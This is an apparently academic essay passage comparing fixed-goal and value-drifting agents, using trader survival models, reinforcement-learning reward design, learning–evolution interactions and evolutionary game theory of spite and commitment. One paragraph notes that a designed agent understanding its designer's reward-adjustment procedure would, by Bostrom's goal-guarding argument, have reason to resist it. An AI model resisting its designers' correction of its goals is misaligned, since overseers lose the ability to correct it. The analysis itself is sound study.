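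Now suppose that both traders have correct beliefs and logarithmic payoffs, and that their discount factors are 0.96 and 0.95. Under these assumptions a trader eats a fraction 1 − β of its wealth in each period and invests the rest, so the patient one eats 4 per cent and the impatient one 5 per cent. The patient agent's consumption, relative to the other's, grows by a factor of

(0.96/0.95)ᵗ

over *t* periods. This is about 2.85 after 100 periods and about 35,000 after 1,000. If they start equally rich, the impatient agent actually consumes more for the first 22 periods. By period 1,000 it owns less than 0.003 per cent of the wealth. If both were more averse to risk, so that doubling their consumption cut the value of another unit to a quarter instead of a half, the factors would be about 1.7 and 190. The impatient agent would still vanish, only more slowly.

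Patience can make up for some mistaken beliefs. Suppose it rains in half of all periods and the impatient agent knows this. The patient agent will still win if it thinks the chance of rain is 55 per cent, but will lose if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent. So the survivor need not have the most accurate beliefs, and the market may go on mispricing claims that depend on rain.

The result depends on assumptions about markets and resources. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find that payoff functions can affect survival when markets are incomplete. For example, a trader that can't buy flood insurance may save as a precaution, and how much it saves depends on its attitude to risk. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold if total resources grow too quickly.

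Growth could reverse the outcome of the example. Suppose total resources grow by 2 per cent a period, and the patient agent is the only one for whom doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter. This agent expects to be so rich later that it sees little point in saving. Its share of the total will shrink toward zero, and the agent with the lower discount factor will end up with nearly everything. A civilization expanding into empty space also has growing resources, so patience alone might not decide who wins there.

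### Selection among goals that never change

Accurate beliefs and patience both help a trader survive, but a trader with fixed goals can freely adopt only the accurate beliefs. If it overestimates the chance of rain, it can keep records and correct its estimate without changing what it wants. Blume and Easley find that, other things equal, complete markets favour traders who learn by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, provided they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Becoming more patient would change what the trader wants, because its discount factor, the weight it gives the future, is part of its final goal.

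The impatient agent can see that its rival saves 96 per cent of its wealth each period, and it could do the same. But judged by its own discount factor of 0.95, doing so would be as bad as losing about 2.4 per cent of its consumption in every period forever. It would keep its share of the wealth only by acting against its goal. If its discount factor drifted up to 0.96, it would also keep its share, but the loss would be just as large when judged by its original discount factor.

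The winning agent never changes its goal. If the two agents start equally rich, the wealth-weighted average discount factor starts at 0.955 and rises almost to 0.96. An economist who looked only at this average might conclude that people had become more patient, but it rises because the impatient agent becomes poor. Carlsmith's locusts could likewise take over the universe without any civilization's values changing.

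A population can therefore adapt even if none of its members do. Blume and Easley show that when traders have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors, wealth moves between them exactly as a Bayesian learner moves probability between theories. Suppose two equally rich traders put the chance of rain at 80 and 50 per cent, and it rains. The first trader's share of the wealth rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. A Bayesian who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the first a probability of about 62 per cent.

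*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that this kind of learning can also reduce accuracy, because when a market selects the most accurate trader, opposite errors no longer cancel out. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50 per cent, and two equally rich, equally patient traders believe it is 40 and 61 per cent. The market's first estimate is 50.5 per cent. The trader who believes 40 per cent is slightly closer to the truth and eventually owns nearly everything, so the market's estimate falls to 40 per cent.

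A fair test of value drift has to include fixed-goal rivals that started with the goal the drifters ended up with. Otherwise, it is easy to give drift too much credit. Suppose a lineage starts with a discount factor of 0.95 and drifts to 0.96 after 100 periods. It will do far better than a lineage that stays at 0.95, but a lineage that had 0.96 from the start will remain 2.85 times as rich as the one that drifted.

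Drifting values are more likely to be an advantage if the most successful goal changes over time. But some fixed goals allow an agent to act as though it had others. A patient agent can spend its savings quickly if an army is about to seize them, whereas an impatient agent has no reason to save as much as a patient one when peace returns. An agent with no final objection to lying can stay honest for as long as honesty helps it, provided it can do so as easily as an agent that values honesty for its own sake.

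## Bounded agents whose goals are built into their heuristics

An agent that has to keep working out that honesty serves its goals does more thinking than one that likes being honest, and it will sometimes get the answer wrong. Animals face this difficulty in nearly everything they do. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but a rat eats because it is hungry and doesn't choose between two seeds by estimating how many grandchildren each will bring.

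### Why animals act on hunger, fear and curiosity

An animal's number of descendants would be nearly useless for deciding what to do in the next minute, because it depends on thousands of small choices and much of the result comes after the animal is dead. Bailey (2024) describes the same problem for simulated animals in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. A large reward for each surviving offspring might encourage everything an animal has to do to raise young. But the animal would have to do many of these things, perhaps several times, before it got any reward, and it is unlikely to do them all by chance.

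Hunger and fear give feedback much sooner. A meal satisfies hunger within minutes, and fear spares a mouse from having to learn about owls from an encounter that might kill it.

The philosopher David Spurrett argues that preferences exist to help animals choose actions efficiently. A trip to a watering hole provides water, but it takes energy and time and may expose the animal to a predator. An animal can handle such choices better if something in it represents how much each option is worth. But Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, says that animals generally don't represent their overall goals, such as reproductive success, so they have to rely on signals that usually, but not always, accompany those goals. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar.

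It is less obvious why animals should want to explore for its own sake, but *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews evidence that they do. The psychologist Clark Hull held that every motive either answers a bodily need, such as thirst, or is learned because something helps satisfy such a need. On his theory, a curious monkey has learned that exploring leads to things like food, so its curiosity is only instrumental. But monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar place than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to do it. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to anything. And when an animal has learned to like something as a sign of food, it loses interest once food stops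 following, whereas exploring keeps its appeal.

So curiosity seems to be a final goal for these animals, even though they probably have it because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Like the pleasure signal in Millgram's account, it steers an animal toward things the animal has no other reason to pursue.

### Designing an inner reward

Computer scientists have turned this into a precise question about reinforcement learning. What should a limited agent want, if somebody is going to judge it by a fixed standard that may differ from what it wants? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the answer as the optimal reward. The agent acts to increase an inner reward *r*, and a fitness function *F* scores its whole life history *h*. The optimal reward is

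*r*′ = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*) | *r*],

which means the reward that gives the highest average fitness over all the environments the agent might meet. Fitness itself is one of the candidates for *r*, so by definition the optimal reward never does worse than fitness. The question is when some other reward does better.

Suppose a robot lives for 20 steps in a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in cell 0, and at each step it stays or moves to a neighbouring cell, then collects any food there. Cell 0 yields 1 unit a step, cell 3 yields 5, and the other two yield nothing. If the robot wants only food and looks one step ahead, it compares 1 unit for staying with nothing for moving, so it stays in cell 0 its whole life and collects 20 units.

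If the robot also gets a bonus of 2 for entering any cell it hasn't been in before, it leaves cell 0, because the bonus is worth more than the food there. It moves through cells 1 and 2 to cell 3, where there is enough food to make it stay. It spends its last 18 steps there and collects 90 units of food, more than four times as much as when food is its only reward.

A robot that plans three steps ahead doesn't need the bonus. It calculates that staying would bring 3 units in three steps and walking to cell 3 would bring 5, so it walks and also collects 90.

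The bonus can also do harm. Suppose cells 1 to 3 are all barren. The one-step planner that wants only food still gets 20 units, but the bonus leads the other planner to the far end of the corridor, where it has no new cells to enter and can't see any food one step away. If it stays put when all its options look equal, it gets no food in its whole life. The best inner reward therefore depends on both the environment and the agent's foresight. A designer who doesn't know which corridor the robot will face should include the bonus as long as the chance of a barren corridor is below 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

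Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the effect of foresight directly. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm but sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to reach it. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. For each planning depth from zero to nine steps, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best inner reward that combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently.

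At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its inner reward. At eight steps or more, no inner reward could beat one for worms alone. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and in some cases a bird with the bonus ate at least as many worms as a bird that looked two steps further ahead and was rewarded only for worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's objective.

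### Hidden worms, dark rooms and closed boxes

A different reward can make up for other limits besides short foresight. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it, and didn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. Over a life of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating worms ate 1.1 on average, birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds with the best inner reward ate 408.7.

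The bird did worse when it wanted only worms than when it acted at random, because it had a false picture of its world. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best inner reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently and only 0.147 to eating. With this reward, the bird's picture of the world was just as false, but it searched the corridors systematically and without stopping.

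Sorg and colleagues ran this experiment for longer and added two more worlds. In one, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares inside a dark room, so it kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. In the second, a strong fan stood in the way and the bird kept trying to push past it. The best inner rewards in both worlds penalized places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong. With these rewards, the bird took the long way round, which an observer might have called a fear of the dark, and it ate far more.

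| World | Worms per 1,000 steps, wanting only worms | With the best inner reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 (remembers where it has looked) |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 (best agent that avoids the room) |
| Fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 (best performance) |

The first row of the table also gives some support to fixed goals. A bird that wanted only worms but remembered where it had looked did better than the forgetful bird with the best inner reward, which got about 65 per cent as many worms. If an agent's memory can be improved, doing so may help more than giving it a new goal, while the inner reward helps an agent whose memory can't be improved.

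An inner reward tuned for one world may also work in others. Sorg and colleagues took a bird with the reward tuned for the dark room and put it in the world with the fan. It ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, nearly as many as with the reward tuned for that world. But both worlds contained a place the bird couldn't predict and a way around it, so avoiding such places worked well in both. Avoiding them would have worked badly if the worms had lived in the dark room.

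Singh and colleagues found that the strength of an inner reward can matter as well as its kind. Their simulated animal lived in a larger grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone made thirst unpleasant. The best penalty was small, though, and some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough.

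In a second experiment the animal had to open boxes to get food. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life, and after that they always held food when closed. The best reward function penalized the animal less when it had just opened a box, even an empty one. The animal therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and already knew how to get the food when it appeared. An animal with a reward based only on fitness had to start learning when the food appeared.

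Of all these experiments, this one is closest to a change in the world that a lineage hasn't adapted to. But Singh and colleagues chose the reward by testing candidates in worlds where food always came in boxes eventually. If food had come on trees instead, an animal that loved boxes would have wasted half its life on them. They also evaluated 54,000 candidate rewards, which would take more than a billion steps even if each were tested for only one life of 20,000 steps. A lineage can spread such a search over many generations, but an individual couldn't do anything like it in one lifetime.

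### Whether curiosity is a goal or a method

An instrumentalist could say that the bird still wants worms and tries neglected corridors only as a method of finding them. In that case, the bird's success shows only that good methods are useful.

This description doesn't fit the simulated bird, because it chooses all its actions by estimating how much reward they will bring. It has no separate list of rules where a designer could write "try the corridor you haven't been to lately", so the designer has to make searching one of its final goals. A bird with such a list could search just as well with worms as its only final goal. So whether an adaptation requires a new final goal depends partly on how the agent stores its goals and its rules of thumb.

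The two birds would behave differently if their limits eased. Similarly, in the barren corridor, a robot that can now see three steps ahead stays in cell 0 if it explores only to find food, because it sees that there is none. If it has a bonus of 2 for each new cell, walking to the end is worth 6 to it and staying is worth 3, so it sets off even though it can see that there is no food.

Engineers have a milder tool, the shaping reward, which gives an agent hints without changing which behaviour is best for it. Singh and colleagues explain why hints often aren't enough. A hint loses its influence as the agent learns, so a hint to open boxes might wear off during the 10,000 steps when the boxes are empty. Hints would help the forgetful bird even less. Its picture of the world is false, so even its best plan for getting worms leaves it stuck. A shaping reward would preserve that plan, so the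 bird needs a reward that changes its plans permanently.

An agent built like this bird already plans as well as it can, so some adaptations won't come from better reasoning about its old goal. This is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed-goal agent can always match a rival whose goals change, but it applies only while the agent's limits last. In the same world, successors with more memory and foresight should have less reason to want anything but the original objective.

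### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

People searched for the rewards in these experiments, whereas Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, left the search to natural selection. Each of their simulated organisms inherited a way of judging whether things were going well, which stayed the same for life. It also inherited tendencies to act, which it could adjust by learning to do more of what led to situations it judged good. Each organism therefore had fixed goals, though the goals of its lineage could change over generations.

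Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. The combination was better than either alone at producing adaptive populations that survived to the end of the simulation. With learning alone, organisms could get better at reaching situations they judged to be good, but selection couldn't improve those judgments, while organisms that relied on evolution alone couldn't correct their behaviour during their lives.

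The result fits the view that lineages gain by letting their goals vary, but it doesn't isolate the effect of goals. When selection could act, it could improve both the organisms' inherited tendencies to act and their judgments. A better test would let the tendencies evolve and hold the judgments fixed. As with the patient and impatient traders, it would also need populations that had good judgments from the start.

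It is also debatable whether the inherited judgments were goals. Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman's simulation evolved secondary rewards directly. An animal learns to like a secondary reward, such as the smell of a kitchen, because it predicts a primary reward, so the liking is normally a heuristic. But the simulated organism had no separate desire for anything its judgments predicted. The judgments were heuristics in relation to selection, but they were also the only goals the organism had.

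### What flexibility costs

Plasticity is biologists' term for the ability to change behaviour within a lifetime. Its great advantage is speed. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) argued that when evolution has to find a complicated combination of traits, each attempt an organism makes to learn can be almost as useful as producing and testing a whole new organism, while being much faster and taking much less energy.

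Suppose an animal thrives only if ten switches in its brain are all set correctly, which is one combination out of 1,024. If the switches are fixed at birth, an animal with nine right does no better than one with none right, so selection can't favour animals that are closer to the right combination. But suppose animals can flip some of the switches during their lives. One born with seven right and the other three free has only eight combinations to try. One born with eight right and two free has only four, so it will usually succeed sooner and have more young, which lets selection favour animals that start with more switches right.

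Learning may then make itself unnecessary. An animal born with all ten switches set correctly wastes no time trying wrong settings, so it will outcompete animals that have to learn if the world stays the same. In Watson and Wiles's *The rise and fall of learning*, simulated neural networks evolve their learning rate along with their connections, and behaviour that earlier networks had to learn becomes innate. This change from learned to inherited behaviour is called the Baldwin effect.

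Plasticity has several disadvantages. An animal has to grow and feed the nervous tissue it learns with, even in years when there is nothing new to learn. It makes mistakes while learning, and some are fatal. Learning can also slow the improvement of inherited traits. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning kept a simulated population viable but hid poorly adapted agents from selection, because they could learn enough to survive. A lineage with bad inherited drives might likewise keep them for a long time if its members were clever enough to work around them.

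Suppose flexibility costs an agent 1 per cent of its growth in every period. A hard-wired rival avoids that cost, but loses 20 per cent of its growth for five periods after each change in the world, while it evolves or otherwise acquires new wiring. Each change therefore costs the rival the equivalent of one full period's growth. The flexible agent loses the same amount over 100 periods, so they break even if the world changes once every 100 periods. In general, the break-even interval is

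*T* = *LD*/*c*,

where *L* is the fraction of growth the rival loses after a change, *D* is how long the loss lasts and *c* is the running cost of flexibility.

If full growth is 5 per cent a period and the world changes every 50 periods, the flexible agent will be about 60 per cent richer than its rival after 1,000 periods. If the world changes only every 200 periods, the rival will be about a quarter richer.

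A fixed-goal agent that works out what to do from its goal resembles the flexible agent here. A lineage whose drives directly produce the right behaviour, and have to change when the world does, resembles the hard-wired one. Built-in goals may therefore do best in stable conditions, and fast change may favour the agent that keeps its goal and reasons from it. This is nearly the reverse of the usual view that value drift saves a lineage when the world changes quickly. But the conclusion depends on the numbers. If the flexible agent also takes five periods to work out what to do, it loses as much as the hard-wired one and also uses resources to stay flexible.

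An agent could also combine built-in drives with the ability to replace them. Suppose it gives up 0.1 per cent of its growth to check whether its drives still work, and loses 20 per cent of its growth for one period whenever it has to replace them. It will then do better than the fully flexible agent if the world changes less often than about once every 22 periods, and better than the hard-wired one if the world changes more often than once every 800. Between those two rates, combining them is the best policy of the three.

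### Where the fixed objective is kept

People who favour fixed goals can best reply to the experiments by agreeing that a bounded agent should sometimes want something other than the objective by which its success is judged, while pointing out that this objective stays the same. It determines which inner reward is best, including when the world changes and a new one is needed. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that uses an agent's experience during its life to change the inner reward little by little, in directions that improve performance on the designer's objective.

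Such a method could help the robot in the barren corridor. If it tracked how much food the robot was getting and where the robot had last found any, then when the robot reached cell 3 and found no food, it could replace the bonus with a reward for each step back. Removing the bonus alone wouldn't be enough, because the robot still couldn't see as far as cell 0. With the new reward, the robot would be home on its sixth step and would collect 15 units instead of none. In the rich corridor, the bonus would never need replacing, and the robot would still collect 90.

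Whether this counts as keeping a fixed goal depends on where the "something" is.

The aim that the drives serve may be stored in the agent itself. A man who knows that he buys too much when he is hungry can eat before he goes shopping. He doesn't calculate the value of every purchase, but he has an aim that his hunger doesn't control, and he uses it to manage his hunger. Similarly, a robot could store the aim of getting food separately and adjust its own bonuses to serve that aim. Its drives would then be instrumental and show instrumental flexibility, even if it acted on them for most of its life without thinking about food. The robot would still need resources to store the aim and check its drives against it.

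The objective may instead belong to a designer, as it does in the experiments with birds. The designer wants worms eaten, and changes what the bird wants so that it will eat more of them. The designer and the bird together have a fixed goal and flexible means, but the bird alone doesn't. If the bird were clever enough to understand the procedure, Bostrom's argument for guarding one's final goals would give it a reason to resist, because it wants to visit neglected corridors and the designer may be about to change that desire. An agent that can reset its own drives has no such conflict if it regards them as tools. So adaptability can depend on whether the part that holds the objective can still control the part that acts.

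Or the objective may exist only in selection, as it seems to for most animals, so that no agent holds it. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but a rat doesn't want descendants in any sense that could make it revise its own hunger. Many people do want children, but that desire competes with their others, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. What selection favours may also change over time. It can favour bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that make neither. Saying that such a lineage has a fixed goal of reproducing therefore describes the process that formed it rather than anything it wants.

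SensorimotorAI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) presents Mani Hamidi's related distinction between instructional and selectionist learning. In instructional learning, feedback such as a reward directs how the learner should change, as when a designer adjusts a bird's reward after counting the worms. In selectionist learning, variants arise without direction from the criterion that will select among them, and some happen to persist, as when a lineage loses its incurious members to starvation.

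An agent can also use a selection process inside itself for its own purposes. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025), which applies evolutionary ideas to the brain and to agents with limited resources, gives the immune system as an example of learning without nerve cells. The body makes many kinds of immune cell, and those that recognize an invader multiply. This selection doesn't change what the person wants. An agent with a stored objective could use competing drives in the same way, much as the gardeners use their colonies.

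Undirected selection has a further disadvantage. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) points out that natural selection climbs by small improvements and can stop short of the best solution, while a perfectly rational chooser compares all the options. This could matter in the corridor, where any bonus below 1 leaves the one-step planner in cell 0 with 20 units of food and any bonus above 1 gets it 90. If a lineage starts with no bonus and changes it in small steps, the first steps bring no extra food, so selection doesn't favour them. The lineage can get the bonus above 1 only by luck, whereas a designer who understood the corridor could set it to 2 at once.

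Bailey's simulation comes closest to testing what changing drives can do when nobody holds a fixed objective. Creatures with limited lifespans eat, move and reproduce in an artificial ecosystem. Each inherits from its mother weights that determine how rewarding different things are, and expectations about how much reward each thing should bring. It updates both from its own experience before passing them on to its offspring. Nobody rewards the creatures for surviving. Bailey reports that populations gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but eventually harmful, increased beneficial behaviour, and responded appropriately to new items in their environment.

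This shows that a lineage can adapt by changing what its members find rewarding. The changes came through experience as well as selection, so they could be faster than selection alone. But Bailey wrote the rule for updating the weights, and it stayed the same while the weights changed. One could see the rule as a fixed method for acquiring goals, though it isn't something the creatures want. The success of changing rewards also doesn't show that creatures with a stored goal of surviving, and enough foresight to pursue it, would have done worse.

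What it means to copy a goal also depends on where the goal is kept. If the gardeners have a separate idea of what a garden is and why they want one, they can pass on that idea exactly and let their descendants dig, prune or programme machines as circumstances require. But if their love of gardens consists entirely of enjoying digging, the smell of wet soil and the sight of green shoots, descendants who inherit perfect copies of those drives will still want to dig on a planet where plants grow in tanks. The descendants can't change the drives and keep the goal, because they have no goal apart from the drives.

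## When others respond to what an agent wants

In the corridor, the food stayed in the same place whatever the robot wanted. But a trading partner, an enemy or a thief who learns what an agent wants may treat it better or worse as a result. This breaks one of the conditions that the case for fixed goals depends on. Having a goal can then bring an advantage that an agent can't get by copying the behaviour the goal produces, because the advantage comes from what others do when they expect that behaviour.

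In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by losing the ability to back down, as long as the other side knows. Another economist, Robert Frank, argued in the 1980s that emotions can commit people in the same way. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 pounds, and getting it back through the courts takes time worth 150. An owner who only wants money will let a thief keep it, and a thief who knows this will take it. An owner who hates theft enough to sue anyway is a worse target, so she probably keeps her bicycle and never has to go to court.

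If the first owner copies her and sues after the theft, he recovers a bicycle worth 100 pounds but loses time worth 150, so he ends up 50 pounds poorer than if he had let it go. The angry owner does better because the thief already expects her to sue when he decides whether to steal.

### Splitting ten units

Two people, a proposer and a responder, have ten units to divide in whole numbers. The proposer offers some to the responder, who accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer wants as many units as possible.

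A materialist responder, who wants only units, accepts an offer of 1 because it is better than nothing. A resentful responder hates unfairness and refuses anything less than 4. A proposer who can see which kind he faces offers 1 to the materialist and 4 to the resentful responder, who gets four times as much without ever having to refuse an offer. The materialist could threaten to refuse 1, but the proposer can see that she will accept it once he offers it, since refusing would leave her with nothing.

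Now suppose the proposer can't see what responders want and knows only that a share *p* of them are resentful. Offering 1 earns him 9(1 − *p*) on average, and offering 4 always earns him 6, so he offers 4 only when *p* is more than one third. When *p* is smaller, he offers 1 to everyone, so materialists get 1 and resentful responders get nothing. When *p* is larger, everyone gets 4, so materialists benefit from other people's resentment. If the proposer can't see who is resentful, then, resentful responders never earn more than materialists, and they earn less when fewer than a third of responders are resentful.

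In most real cases, proposers can tell the two kinds apart only some of the time. Suppose they can do so in a fraction *q* of encounters. While *p* is below one third, resentful responders get 4*q* on average and materialists get 1, so resentful responders do better if *q* is more than a quarter. Once *p* is above one third, resentful responders get 4 every time, while materialists get only 1 whenever a proposer recognises them, so resentful responders do better if *q* is above zero. Resentment may therefore need fairly good visibility to become common, but very little once it is.

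People sometimes turn down unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off, both in laboratories and outside them (Alger and Weibull, 2018, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*). This is evidence that this kind of resentment exists, but people could have acquired it for other reasons.

### What the evolutionary models prove

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a method in 1992, in which evolution acts on what individuals want and only indirectly on what they do. Individuals inherit preferences, meet at random and act to get what they want, but their evolutionary success depends only on their material payoffs, such as food or money. Güth and Yaari studied a simple game in which the players knew each other's preferences. They found that a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it was common, a few newcomers with other preferences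 would do worse. Using a later model, Güth argues in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) that individuals with an incentive to harm those who have harmed them can be more successful, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

Material payoff in these models corresponds to influence in the dispute about fixed goals. Gardeners who have postponed all their gardens for now want as many resources as they can get, so they behave like materialists. If a resentful or generous rival can gather more than a materialist, it can also gather more than these gardeners.

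Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied games with two players in identical positions and a limited number of actions. They allowed almost any preferences over the outcomes and assumed a very large population in which any two members are equally likely to meet. According to Alger and Weibull's summary, they proved that if players can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members play the strategy that has the highest payoff when everyone plays it.

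The prisoner's dilemma shows how an agent's preferences can affect its payoff by changing how others treat it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two materialists, who care only about their own payoffs, both defect and get 1. Suppose newcomers arrive who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. They recognise materialists and defect against them, but can cooperate with each other. If they do, and they make up 1 per cent of the population, they average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, while materialists still average 1. A materialist can't get the extra payoff by cooperating, because the newcomers see that it wants to exploit them and defect against it.

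Dekel and his co-authors also proved that if players can't see each other's preferences, a stable population must behave as materialists would in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Alger and Weibull proved for a wider range of games that when preferences are hidden, materialists do better than any small group of newcomers who would behave differently from them.

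When goals are hidden, selection favours materialists only if people mix at random. Alger and Weibull find that if people meet others like themselves more often than chance would predict, as relatives and neighbours do, selection favours those who give some weight to how they would fare if the other person did the same. This is not an exception to strategy-stealing, because nobody is responding to anyone else's goals. Members of a lineage that share a final goal can cooperate for the sake of that goal.

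Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a more general result about games where players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much effort to put in. A distortion, such as spite, generosity or overconfidence, makes a player want something other than its true payoff. They show that in almost every such game, some amount of almost any kind of distortion raises the player's true payoff when others can see the distortion.

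The reason is a simple piece of calculus. Let π(*x*, *y*) be a player's true payoff when it does *x* and its rival does *y*, and let τ be the strength of the distortion. A small change in τ alters the payoff at the rate

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/dτ) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/dτ).

A player with no distortion has already chosen the best *x*, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero and the first term vanishes. Slightly distorting its own behaviour therefore barely lowers its payoff. The second term measures the effect of the rival's response. This term is almost never exactly zero, so a little distortion helps, in the original direction if the term is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

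Heifetz and colleagues conclude that a population in which more successful types grow at the expense of less successful ones won't settle on pure payoff-maximisers. Their mathematics also applies when successful types gain a larger share of all dealings instead of having more offspring, which is close to the idea of influence. But the theorem doesn't support random changes of goal, since the wrong distortion, or too much of the right one, makes a player worse off. It also gives no general result for games with only a few possible actions.

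### Spite on a lake

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a case where spite helps. Two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. If one makes effort *x* and the other makes effort *y*, the first gets a payoff of

(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*².

Two materialists each choose an effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16. Suppose a spiteful fisher replaces one of them. She wants to maximise her own payoff minus half of her rival's, so she fishes harder, at an effort of about 4.52. The remaining materialist foresees this and cuts his effort to about 3.87, because her extra fishing makes his own less rewarding. She gets about 16.02 and he gets about 14.98.

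A materialist who copies her effort doesn't get the same result. If he fishes at 4.52 while his rival expects an ordinary materialist and stays at 4, he gets only about 15.73, less than if he had stayed at 4 himself. He could get 16.02 by fishing first and letting his rival see his effort, because the rival would then respond to the effort itself. So in this game, a visible goal makes up for being unable to move first.

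The spread of spite makes everybody poorer, so a lineage can end up with less than it had before even when its new goal wins every contest with the old one. Two spiteful fishers of this kind get about 14.8 each. By Alger's formula, evolution should settle on a milder spite that subtracts a fifth of the rival's payoff, and two fishers with that preference get about 15.6 each.

Materialists don't always disappear, either. Alger and Weibull describe a contest in which two players get −1 each if both fight and 2 each if both yield. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. When two materialists meet, each fights two thirds of the time, and they average about 0.67. Materialists always yield to a bully, who they know will fight no matter what, so the first few bullies get nearly 4. But bullies who meet each other get −1. The two types do equally well when ten thirteenths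 of the population are bullies, and everyone then averages about 0.15. An agent that kept wanting only its payoff would be as well off as the bullies at that point, though much worse off than before they arrived.

Which goal helps an agent depends on how people's efforts affect each other. Fishers make each other's effort less productive, so a fisher benefits from a goal that leads them to fish more and others to fish less. When people hunt large animals together, one person's effort makes another's more worthwhile. Others then work harder alongside someone who cares about them, so a hunter benefits from being somewhat altruistic. Alger and Weibull suggest that natural selection may therefore have sustained more altruism among people who hunted big game than among people who gathered roots and insects.

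If the big game died out and a people had to compete for roots, visible altruism might become a disadvantage, even if everyone understood the new situation perfectly. They could easily change their behaviour, but others would keep responding to their altruism for as long as they had it.

Rivals don't need to know exactly what an agent wants for this effect to hold. In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, players overrate or underrate the return on their own efforts, and rivals observe this bias with some error. As long as the error is limited, pure payoff-maximisers still don't take over. Heifetz and colleagues add that people who interact over several rounds can sometimes settle into the same pattern by adjusting to each other's behaviour. For example, someone can learn that few fish are left after a particular neighbour has been out, without knowing that the neighbour acts from spite.

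### Contracts, delegates and reputations

A fixed-goal agent can often get the benefits of commitment without changing what it wants. The materialist who faces a proposer could sign a contract to forfeit 4 units if she accepts less than 4. Accepting 3 would leave her with −1, so she would refuse. A proposer who had read the contract would offer 4. She would then get as much as the resentful responder does while still wanting only units.

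Such contracts need a reliable enforcer. If the proposer offers 1 anyway, the responder and whoever would collect the forfeit both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing that unit. A proposer who expects this will offer 1. Contracts also cover only the situations foreseen by the people who wrote them, whereas someone who resents unfairness will resent unforeseen kinds of it too.

An agent can also appoint a delegate. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem applies here too, so in almost every game a player can gain by having someone with different preferences play on its behalf. In an earlier example from Fershtman and Judd (1987), retold by Alger and Weibull, two firms sell the same product, and each owner can reward a manager for sales as well as profit.

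Suppose the price is 100 minus the two firms' combined output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner rewards sales by the right amount, and the other firm's manager knows it, the first firm makes 30 units and the second cuts back to 15. The first earns 450 and the second 225. If both owners reward sales, each choosing the best scheme given the other's, each firm makes 24 units and earns 288.

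The owners want profit throughout, so this is a good example of instrumental flexibility. The delegate must have real control over the decision, because a rival who expects the owner to overrule an aggressive manager won't back down. But the delegate needn't control the proceeds. The gardeners could send a resentful negotiator to divide the ten units and still spend their share on gardens, as long as the negotiator charges less than 3 units and doesn't take bribes.

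The agent could also build a reputation. A materialist who refuses an offer of 1 loses one unit, but if later proposers take her for a resentful person and offer 4, she gains three units each time. This works well while her goal is hidden. It fails if proposers can see that she is a materialist and everybody knows there will be exactly ten encounters. She will accept 1 in the tenth, since she has no reputation left to protect. Refusing in the ninth can't improve that last offer, so she will accept 1 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. She gets 10 units in total, while a visibly resentful responder gets 40. Building a reputation is more likely to work if nobody knows which encounter will be the last, because refusing may then always improve later offers.

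### When a goal recommends its own replacement

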